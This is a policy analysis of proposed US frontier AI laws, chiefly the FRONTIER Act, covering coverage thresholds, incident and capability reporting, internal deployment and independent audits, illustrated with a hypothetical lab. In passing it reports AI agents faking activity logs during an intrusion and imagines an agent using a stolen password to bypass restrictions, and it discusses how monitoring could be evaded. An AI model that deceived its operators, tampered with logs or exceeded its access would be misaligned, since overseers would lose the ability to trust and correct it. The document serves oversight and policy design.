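The main federal bill on this subject began as part of a much larger proposal. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would have displaced some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

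On July 23 Obernolte introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. One of them, Scott Franklin, said it focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

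The bill has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

| Tier | Coverage test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | publish a report when it deploys a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | publish a safety framework; register; summarise risks from internal use; undergo a yearly audit |
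| Very large frontier developer | also had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | hire a licensed independent verifier |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to fall in the upper tiers. The Act defines a large frontier developer as one that "both" had the revenue "and" incurred the spending, and its definition of a very large one has the same structure. The sponsors' summary, Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, describes these tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", which could suggest that spending alone decides, but it also joins the revenue and spending figures with "plus".

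The example lab is therefore only a frontier developer. If it has spent $2 billion a year on computing for three years, its $6 billion total is six times the spending figure for the large tier, but it stays out of that tier because it has no revenue. It would not have to publish a framework, send anyone a summary of the risks from internal use, or register, so the government might not know about it.

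The bill would still improve on SB 53 in some ways. It counts the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and the lab would have to report it within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's internal use in an emergency, whatever the developer's tier. But if the lab switched to the efficient method described above, its new model would not be a frontier model, and the lab would not have to report the theft of that model's weights.

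In exchange, states would no longer be able to fill the gap. The summary says the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. SB 53 forbids the example lab from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, while the bill forbids them only in the report that accompanies a deployment, which the lab never has to write.

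Several other details of the wording matter to a lab like this one:

- **Interest.** Like SB 53, the bill doesn't define gross revenue. If interest counted, an average balance of about $420 million at 4% would earn $50 million in three years. The example lab has raised $10 billion, so this one definition could move it up a tier.
- **Affiliates.** The revenue and spending figures include a developer's affiliates, but the bill describes these only as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns a lab directly. Ball's draft covers direct and indirect control and treats a 25% voting stake as enough.
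- **Unfinished training runs.** SB 53 covers a developer that "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. The House bill mentions starting to train a frontier model but not intention, so a lab with the cluster above might argue that it wasn't covered until the 29th day.
- **Later changes.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill tells this official to take better algorithms into account, although better algorithms are mainly a reason for a lower compute threshold.

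The bill measures spending better than Ball's draft does. It counts money "paid or incurred" even if the lab spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, so a $1 billion purchase of chips for training would count in full.

The simplest amendment would delete the revenue condition from the large tier. The example lab would then owe that tier's duties but remain below the top tier's $10 billion spending threshold. Joining the spending and revenue conditions with "or" instead of "and" would also cover the lab, but it would extend the large tier to any frontier developer with a little over $50 million in sales in three years, even if it spent far less than $1 billion.

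### Whether a revenue condition protects start-ups

Supporters of revenue tests say the tests spare young companies compliance costs. Chilson, who thinks SB 53's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, acknowledges a practical case for the exemption. Safety programs are expensive, and a law that applied to everyone could protect the biggest companies from new competitors. A lab with no revenue also has to pay for compliance with its investors' money.

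Chilson replies that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". If the law exists to reduce the risk from capable models, the developer's sales are irrelevant. This argument shows an inconsistency but not how to fix it. Someone who shares Chilson's doubts about the risk could fix it by repealing the duties for large companies too.

The only companies that a revenue condition protects and a spending condition doesn't are frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion in three years and earned $50 million or less. That describes the example lab and very few other companies. The House bill would already not cover an ordinary start-up that has raised $30 million, because the start-up is far below the bill's $1 billion spending threshold and can't afford a run of 10^26 operations.

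Some of those few might be challengers that would make the market less concentrated, so the law could give them more time to comply. After the law's first year, the bill gives a newly qualified developer 90 days to publish its framework. A company without revenue could have six months instead. That would help with the cost of setting up a compliance program without exempting the company for as long as it sells nothing.

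### The example lab under each test

The results below assume that the lab has spent $2 billion a year for three years and that interest does not count as revenue.

| Test | The example lab's figure | Does it cover the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million a year | none | no |
| More than 10^26 training operations | 3×10^26 | yes |
| More than 10^25 training operations | 3×10^26 | yes |
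| More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour | yes |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | 3×10^26 operations | yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | no revenue; $6 billion spent | no |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier without the revenue condition | $6 billion spent | yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | no revenue; $6 billion spent | no, on both counts |
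| More than $1 billion in AI research spending last year or planned this year | $2 billion a year | yes |
| At least $1 billion in AI research spending over 36 months, as in Ball's draft | $6 billion | yes, once audited accounts show it |
| More than 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | 3×10^26 operations; $2 billion a year | yes |
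| Valuation above $700 million | $32 billion | almost certainly |
| More than $1 billion raised | $10 billion | yes |
| Demonstrated dangerous capability | only the lab can test the model | unknown |

Small changes to the lab would change some of these results. If it had used the efficient method for its only model, it would fall below every test set at 10^26, including all three tiers of the House bill, but a spending test would still cover it. If a chipmaker supplied three-quarters of the lab's computing in exchange for shares and the law counted only cash, the lab's counted spending would fall to $500 million a year, below a $1 billion test, while its training compute stayed the same. And if the lab earned $60 million from a pilot with a few customers, the House bill would move it into the large tier, even though its model would be no more capable.

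A lab can fairly easily stay under a compute threshold or a spending threshold, but staying under both is much harder. The safest rule for a lab with no product would therefore cover any company that either has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI, counting donated and discounted computing at market price. This rule will sometimes cover a company whose expensive models turn out to be weak. That company would have to write a safety framework it didn't yet need, but doing so would cost little compared with the billion dollars it was already spending.

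## Deciding what is reported, when and to whom

Once a coverage test brings the example lab under a law, the drafter has to choose what triggers each report. California and New York tie their main public report to the deployment of a model, which may never happen at this lab. A law can also require a report when a lab plans a large training run, finishes it, notices that the model can do something dangerous, starts using the model internally, or has an accident. These events can happen at any frontier lab, whether or not it sells anything. The law can add a report on a fixed date to catch gradual changes.

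### Reports under Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. According to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected that work from attackers, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws.

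None of this depended on revenue or a release. The order used the 10^26 threshold, so the example lab would have had to report its run before starting it.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed reporting rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies would have filed quarterly reports covering, among other things, any training run above the threshold that they planned to start within six months. They would also have had to answer the Bureau's questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. That power is useful because officials can ask about whatever a vague report leaves out.

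President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), and the proposed rule never took effect. He considered the requirement to submit safety tests too burdensome, according to CIO Dive. In June 2026 he signed an order that sets up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and deciding which models to treat as "covered frontier models" (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). But developers submit their models for review voluntarily (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*), so a secretive lab can decline. If legislators want a duty to survive a change of president, they need to put it in a statute.

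### Before and after a training run

A notice of a planned run can be short. It should give the expected number of operations, the location and owner of the computers, the start and end dates, the tests the lab will run along the way, and the results that would make it stop. The example lab would already have most of this in its own plan for the run.

The notice matters most because it tells the regulator that the lab exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how officials cannot demand information from a company until they know the law covers it, but need that information to find out.

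If the law requires a lab to report only its "planned activities", the lab could comply with one sentence about a large research run in the coming year. A form with fixed fields would prevent this. The law could also require an amended notice if the expected number of operations changes by more than 25%.

After the training run, the lab can report how many operations it used, where it keeps copies of the weights, who can access them, and its first full set of test results. The regulator can compare these with the plan. Because training may have no clear end, the law could count the reporting deadline from when the main run stops or when staff first use the model for other work, whichever comes first.

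Test results can also be uninformative. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering. They acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high for these tests to tell them apart. A regulator needs to be able to replace such tests. It also needs to know how the lab ran each test, since a model can score much higher with good instructions and tools. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, would put the instructions, tools and scoring rules in a technical annex.

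### When a lab first observes a dangerous capability

In October 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that a lab inform the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, instead of waiting for a release. They disagreed about SB 1047, but both worried that a company could build a world-changing system in secret. Under their plan, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), the lab would reveal only that it had the capability, not how it had achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the lab.

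An early warning gives other people time to prepare. If a model can explain a new way to make a biological weapon, for example, biosecurity experts need to know while they can still act. For this reason, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that labs should disclose a capability close to when they notice it.

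The example lab has no safety plan, so it could decide that no capability had to be reported. A statute can prevent this by defining the capabilities itself, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) does. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on June 25. The bill covers capabilities that could help people attack important software or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that could greatly speed up AI research. A developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that a model had such a capability.

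The bill has no revenue condition, so it could cover the example lab. But the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to include, and could easily overlook a lab that had never reported its training run.

The bill could also fail in its purpose because it counts a model's ability to speed up AI research only if the model shows it "when unprompted". The example lab's agents do research because staff tell them to, so the lab could argue that it has nothing to report. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix this.

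The evidence behind a finding matters as much as the finding. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Outsiders could criticise this because Anthropic had published its reasoning, which they would not have seen if the company had only ticked a box for "no dangerous capability found".

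A lab could avoid reporting dangerous capabilities by not testing for them, so the law should require certain tests at set points, such as halfway through training and at the end, and require the lab to report negative results too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges even OpenAI, which publishes a great deal about its testing, to make its risk thresholds measurable and to commit to notifying the authorities when it crosses one.

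### When internal use begins

According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. The public eventually learned about both models, but the example lab could use its model for years without announcing it, so a report on internal use may be the only account of what the model does.

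The difficulty is deciding when use begins. SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively internally" but, as Kwon and Casper point out, never defines the phrase. They discuss two approaches:

- **What the model does.** A report would be due when the lab relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Charnock and colleagues offer a suitable list of "privileged tasks", which includes AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure.
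- **How much computing the model uses.** A report would be due when the model's total use passed a fixed number of operations. If the limit were 10^24, the example lab would reach it in about seven hours using its whole cluster, or in 29 days using 1% of it.

A computing limit is easier to check than a definition based on tasks, but one agent with access to the weights could do great damage long before reaching that limit. A definition based on tasks covers that agent but depends on the lab's honesty. The law could use both and require the report as soon as either is met.

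Labs should also report before they start using a model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that, before using a highly advanced system internally, labs give selected government agencies a document on its abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic has already carried out a review of this kind, setting aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview before wide internal use, although a day is not long for such a powerful model.

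Delaney and colleagues organize the contents as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It covers two dangers: the model might misbehave on its own, or an employee might misuse or steal it. For each, the lab discusses three things:

- **Means:** whether the model or employee has the ability to cause serious harm and hide it.
- **Motive:** whether there are signs that they would want to. For a model, this includes tests in which it appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave.
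- **Opportunity:** whether access limits and monitoring would stop them.

Arguments about means tend to weaken as models improve. If the example lab argues that its model is not skilled enough to escape, the lab may need a different argument a few months later.

Charnock and colleagues suggest four initial disclosures: the worrying behavior a lab monitors and how it would respond, how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards the lab uses, and what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. The second needs rewording for the example lab, which has no public model. The lab could compare its internal model with the best one the public can use, whoever made it.

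A regulator can do more with numbers than with phrases like "appropriate human oversight", which labs can use to fill such a report. If a lab reports that people review only a tenth of the agents' changes to the training code, and that agents work for nine hours before anyone checks on them, an expert can see the danger at once. Delaney and colleagues would also make labs give the best arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence.

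### Accidents and near misses

Moran's bill defines a reportable incident much more broadly than SB 53 does. Its definition includes attempts to steal a model's weights that had a credible chance of success, and attempts by a model to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to other systems. The definition would very probably have covered OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. A developer would also have to report a near miss in which only luck prevented serious harm, for instance if an agent would have attacked a power company had the company's server not been down that day.

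The first report would describe what happened, when the developer found out, the suspected cause and any known risk to public safety. The developer would have to send more information as it became available. This makes a short deadline practical, because the developer can report before it fully understands the incident. Without the follow-up requirement, it could report that it was investigating and never disclose what it found.

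A broad definition can also produce more reports than officials can review. If the example lab ran 10,000 agents and each tried to get around a restriction once a month, the lab would have more than 300 incidents a day. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that incident reporting works only with clearly scoped definitions. It is right about this, even though its members have an interest in reporting less. A law could require immediate reports of serious incidents and a quarterly count of minor ones, with a few examples. A sudden rise in the count might be the first sign of a problem with a new model.

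### Reports on fixed dates

Small changes can add up without triggering a report. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company can describe each change as minor.

Charnock and colleagues would keep the state laws' quarterly schedule, with a report every 90 days, or sooner if the lab significantly changes how it uses its models. Delaney and colleagues would also require a report every three months, and would give a lab 14 days to update its safety case if something undermined it. When little has changed, the quarterly report can mostly confirm the previous one.

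Figures that show how quickly a lab is automating its research would be especially useful. Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing what a lab spends on running models for research with what it pays its human researchers. Suppose the example lab spent $500 million a year, a quarter of its computing budget, on running research agents and $60 million a year on pay for its 60 employees. If spending on agents doubled in six months, a regulator would know that the lab was quickly automating more of its research.

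A lab that must report regularly can easily copy its last report, change the date and add that nothing material has happened. This is harder if the law requires the same figures in the same units every time. The Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting framework that the G7 countries back, left the format open. In a Brookings study of its first reports, Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that this flexibility had attracted a wide range of participants but made their reports hard to compare. It was also unclear who the reports were for.

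### Publishing, filing confidentially or waiting

Publication lets independent experts find mistakes that the lab and the regulator have missed. It also addresses Ball and Kokotajlo's fear that only AI companies and senior officials will know about the most capable systems, a situation they consider incompatible with a republican form of government. They therefore want labs to publish redacted safety cases, without needing the government's approval. But a company writes more cautiously for the public, and it may avoid investigating its own weaknesses if it will have to publish what it finds.

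A confidential report can contain much more, but it helps only if officials read it and can act on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would at least require the new Under Secretary of Commerce to review every report a developer submits. Moran's bill would send news of the most urgent incidents to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, but it would also bar any government from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty itself. This protection should make labs more candid, but drafters should state clearly that responding to a danger includes ordering a lab to pause its model.

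Anonymous publication is a compromise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly report on incidents, beginning by January 1, 2028, with the companies' names removed. But there are so few frontier labs that if the report described an accident at "a developer with no public models", many readers would guess which lab it was. If officials removed every such detail, readers might learn only how many incidents had occurred.

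METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how a system of private and public reports can work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which private facts it could disclose, and published a joint report that the companies had no right to veto. However, the companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported or of little relevance, and acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies. A law could keep both kinds of report and bar companies from withdrawing.

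Delayed publication protects information while it is most valuable, but the delay needs an end date. If a developer deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the FRONTIER Act would let it postpone its public report until it first deploys the model without those obligations. If a law applied the same rule to internal use, the example lab's report could stay secret forever. A fixed one-year delay would work better, with an extension only if the regulator found a specific security reason.

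The best arrangement for the example lab is probably a full report to the regulator straight away, a short public summary when internal use begins, and a redacted version of the full report a year later.

### Trade secrets and redaction

Information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it valuable. At an AI lab, this definition covers far more than weights and algorithms. Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that even the fact that a lab has achieved a certain capability might qualify.

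Hattingh examined four state bills, including an earlier version of SB 53, that let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets. Since the example lab has published nothing, it could claim almost everything as a trade secret. It might redact its model's size, test methods, results and safeguards, leaving little more than a name and a date in the public report. Some of these claims would be valid, but nobody outside the company could tell which.

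Hattingh proposes two changes. The first is a public-interest exception that would prevent a lab from using trade secrecy to withhold information people need to understand a catastrophic risk. The lab could still redact it for another reason, such as national security. The second is a procedure for the state's attorney general to review redactions and, after hearing from the company, challenge them. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already work in a similar way.

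The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. A developer would have to justify each redaction in the published document, keep the hidden text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But the bill has no public-interest exception, and it leaves the standards for those justifications to later regulations.

Publishing trade secrets also raises a constitutional question, because trade secrets count as property and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing a pesticide maker's data could be a taking if the government had promised secrecy when the company submitted it, but not if the company submitted it after the law changed and the promise ended. Companies may be protected even without an explicit promise. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts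 law on publishing cigarette ingredients, partly because tobacco companies had long been able to keep them secret.

Before any lab files a report, the legislature should state in the law what it may want to publish. The longer a lab raises money on the understanding that everything stays secret, the stronger its argument that publication is a taking of its property. Confidential reports avoid most of this problem because they leave the secret's commercial value intact.

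### Theft and faster rivals

A detailed report could help someone steal the model's weights. If the example lab described which employees can copy the weights and which alarms would go off, a spy would know whom to approach and what to avoid. Delaney and colleagues would put this information in a separate confidential annex. They compare it to the results of security tests, which companies rarely publish. They add that a misbehaving model might read a public description of how the lab monitors it.

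Some safety information is less sensitive. Charnock and colleagues distinguish descriptions of how a lab trains a model to behave well, which reveal few specific weaknesses, from descriptions of the monitors that catch bad behavior, which an attacker could use to evade them. A lab can publish its safety training methods and describe its monitors only to the regulator.

Confidential filing would put sensitive reports from every frontier lab in one place, which would make the regulator a target for theft. It can limit the damage from a breach by not collecting model weights, source code or exact training methods. Officials could also read the most sensitive documents at the lab instead of keeping copies.

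The concern about rivals is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues accept that if a lab disclosed a large shift of computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own research. Ball and Kokotajlo would disclose only that a lab has a capability, but even that can help a rival by showing that the goal is achievable and worth more investment. Secrecy can also lead labs to speed up, since a lab that knows nothing about its competitors may assume they are ahead.

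For this reason, labs should report a capability to the regulator first. The regulator can warn the people who need to prepare, such as software companies or public health agencies, and later publish a notice that does not name the lab. Rivals would still learn something from the notice, but not which lab to copy.

A reader of the Transformer article asked whether mandatory disclosure might drive models "underground". Some labs might release less if releasing a model meant answering more questions. But a duty based on training and internal use would apply whether or not a lab released its model, so the lab would gain little by keeping it private.

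### One year at the example lab

The calendar below covers the year in which the example lab trains its model. The 90-day training run starts on February 1 and ends on May 1. On April 12, tests show that the unfinished model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The lab's agents begin work on June 1. On August 20, one of them uses a stolen password to get around a restriction. On October 15, the lab lets its agents start training runs without human approval.

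| Due date | Report | Main contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2 | Planned run, 30 days ahead | expected operations, location, security, planned tests | regulator |
| March 31 | Quarterly | progress of the run, any change of plan | regulator |
| April 19 | Dangerous capability, within 7 days | what the model can do, the evidence, immediate precautions | regulator; anonymous public notice within 90 days |
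| May 15 | End of training, within 14 days | actual operations, test results, copies of the weights | regulator |
| May 31 | Internal use, before it begins | safety case, tasks, permissions, human review | regulator; short public summary |
| June 30 | Quarterly | spending on agents, share of changes that people review, minor incidents | regulator |
| August 23 | Serious incident, within 72 hours | what happened, suspected cause, current danger | regulator |
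| September 3 | Updated safety case, within 14 days of the incident | why the safeguard failed, what the lab has changed | regulator |
| September 30 | Quarterly | same figures as in June | regulator |
| October 29 | Updated safety case, within 14 days of the new permission | new risks and limits on the agents | regulator |
| December 31 | Quarterly | same figures as in September | regulator |

The public would see redacted versions of the full reports a year after the lab filed them, except for the annex on insider threats.

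The lab would file 11 reports in this unusually eventful year. If each took four people a week, they would take 44 person-weeks in total, roughly one full-time job in a company of 60. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the costs, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a lab lists its internal models and decides how to collect the information. They expect later reports to be inexpensive for developers that already publish safety documents, so the example lab would probably need longer at first. In a year with no large training run, new dangerous capabilities, major changes in use or serious incidents, it would file only the four quarterly reports.

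## Having outsiders check what a lab reports

The example lab itself writes all 11 reports in its calendar. It has no outside users who might catch a false claim, so a regulator must either trust the reports or send someone in to check them.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what laws require companies to disclose about training data and what anyone does to verify it. Training data also illustrates why the checking has to happen inside the company. A model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it, so someone who can only question the model cannot establish what its developer trained it on.

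### What an auditor can check without a product

The best starting point is the computing budget, because suppliers' invoices limit what the lab can have done. At $2 per chip-hour, the example lab's $2 billion buys one billion chip-hours a year. An auditor could account for them like this:

1. The reported training run used 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours.
2. If the lab spent $500 million on running research agents, they used another 250 million.
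3. The other 534 million should consist of small experiments, tests, failed runs and idle time.
4. A second run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, so the unexplained part could hide seven such runs.

The auditor therefore has to go through the cluster's job-scheduling records and ask about the large jobs. A 7% error in the yearly total would be enough for the auditor to miss a run that the lab should have reported. Similarly, Shen and colleagues point out that it is very hard to confirm that a company has listed all the training data it used. The invoices help because they give the auditor a total that the lab did not produce.

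An auditor can check a lab's claims about internal use by sampling. Suppose the lab reports that a person reviews every change its agents make to the training code. If the auditor picks 300 changes at random and finds a recorded review for each, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of changes went unreviewed. The recorded times also show whether a review took ten minutes or ten seconds. A sample is much less likely to find a single agent that stole a password, and the agents may have tampered with the records. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack, so an auditor should prefer logs kept on machines that the agents cannot alter.

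The auditor can check the security of the weights by comparing the accounts that can copy them with the list of current staff, then trying to break in and seeing whether an alarm goes off. It can also rerun some of the lab's evaluations, after checking that the model being tested is the one the agents run on. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights would confirm this in minutes.

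Finally, the auditor can read board minutes and interview staff to check whether the lab's decisions followed its frontier AI framework. The example lab has no framework, so a law that requires this kind of audit must also require the lab to write one.

### Compliance or adequacy

Illinois will require independent audits of whether a lab kept its promises, but not of whether those promises were good enough. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and its audit requirement goes further than the California and New York laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, and the auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's framework requirements, according to Wilson Sonsini. Cooley (2026) sees a wider move from asking companies to document how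 they manage risk to asking them to show that the process works, and compares the audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act. The requirement applies only to "large frontier developers", which California and New York define by revenue, so it probably doesn't cover the example lab.

A compliance audit is only as demanding as the framework it checks the lab against. On October 15, the example lab lets its agents start training runs without human approval. The auditor will report a breach if the lab's framework forbids this, but may find nothing wrong if the lab has promised only "appropriate oversight".

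*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, so that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require both kinds of audit. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones would also need a licensed independent verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. The example lab, which has no revenue, would need neither.

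The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This is hard to judge for any model, and harder for one that serves only its developer's research. Nearly all the benefits of the example lab's model would come from what it might help to build. A lab that expects its next model to cure diseases could use that hope to justify great risk today. Narrower questions would work better, such as whether a well-funded thief could copy the weights, or whether staff could shut down every agent within an hour.

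Minimum standards would also make it harder for a lab to pass a compliance audit with vague promises. The bill gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue regulations on what a framework must contain. A reasonable rule for the example lab would combine a yearly compliance audit against such standards with a judgment of whether its framework is adequate on a few of the most dangerous matters.

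The audits that California dropped from SB 53 would have started in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They would not have covered the example lab either, because the bill already had a revenue threshold.

### How much access the auditor gets

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how its managers make safety decisions. Auditors could interview staff and see the inner workings of models, training processes, governance documents, and records of how the company allocates its computing power.

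Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** involves some outside testing with limited access, similar to what labs already arrange, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).
- **Level 2** gives auditors more private information, so they rely less on the company's own statements and can assess risks across the company.
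- **Levels 3 and 4** require auditors to take progressively less for granted. At Level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

The paper recommends Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. A lab with no product should start at Level 2 even if its model is not among the best. When a company has a public model, evidence from academics and customers can partly make up for a shallow audit.

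Deeper access makes leaks more likely. An auditor who visits a rival the next month can carry the example lab's ideas there without copying a file. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. At the example lab, the auditors would need to bring their own system, because they could not safely rely on summaries by the model they were checking.

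A developer can also use security rules to frustrate an audit. For the yearly audit, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. Auditors can work under such rules, but checking a billion chip-hours without taking notes would be very slow. For licensed verifiers, the bill requires the developer to tailor its restrictions narrowly and the verifier to report any material limit on access. Both requirements should apply to every audit, because readers who know what the auditor could not see can judge how far to trust the auditor's opinion.

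### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer hires its own auditor or verifier. For the yearly audit, the bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. Illinois has a similar ban on financial interests, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A lab could still choose a lenient firm and replace one that found problems. There are perhaps ten frontier labs to audit, so losing one client could cost an auditor a large part of its income.

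The bans may also not cover an owner that the lab and its auditor share. If one of the example lab's 25 funds also owned a large stake in the auditing firm, the fund would profit from a favorable report even if neither company had a direct interest in the other.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Working with the state regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years:

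- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- A second team revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

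The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them. It cannot fully show which change mattered most, because the plants got all the new rules at once. A smokestack is also easier to audit than an AI lab. The law set a numerical limit, and a second team with the same instrument could check the reading. Some facts about a lab can be checked in a similar way, such as its chip-hours, the number of people who can copy its weights, or its score on a fixed test. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate, because that is a matter of judgment.

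For the example lab, a regulator could copy most of the Gujarat design. It would charge each covered lab a fee, pay auditors a fixed rate from the pooled fees, and randomly assign each lab an auditor with no conflict of interest. A second team would repeat perhaps a fifth of the checks. The lab could object to an auditor who had worked for a rival, but could not pick the replacement. Along similar lines, Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms.

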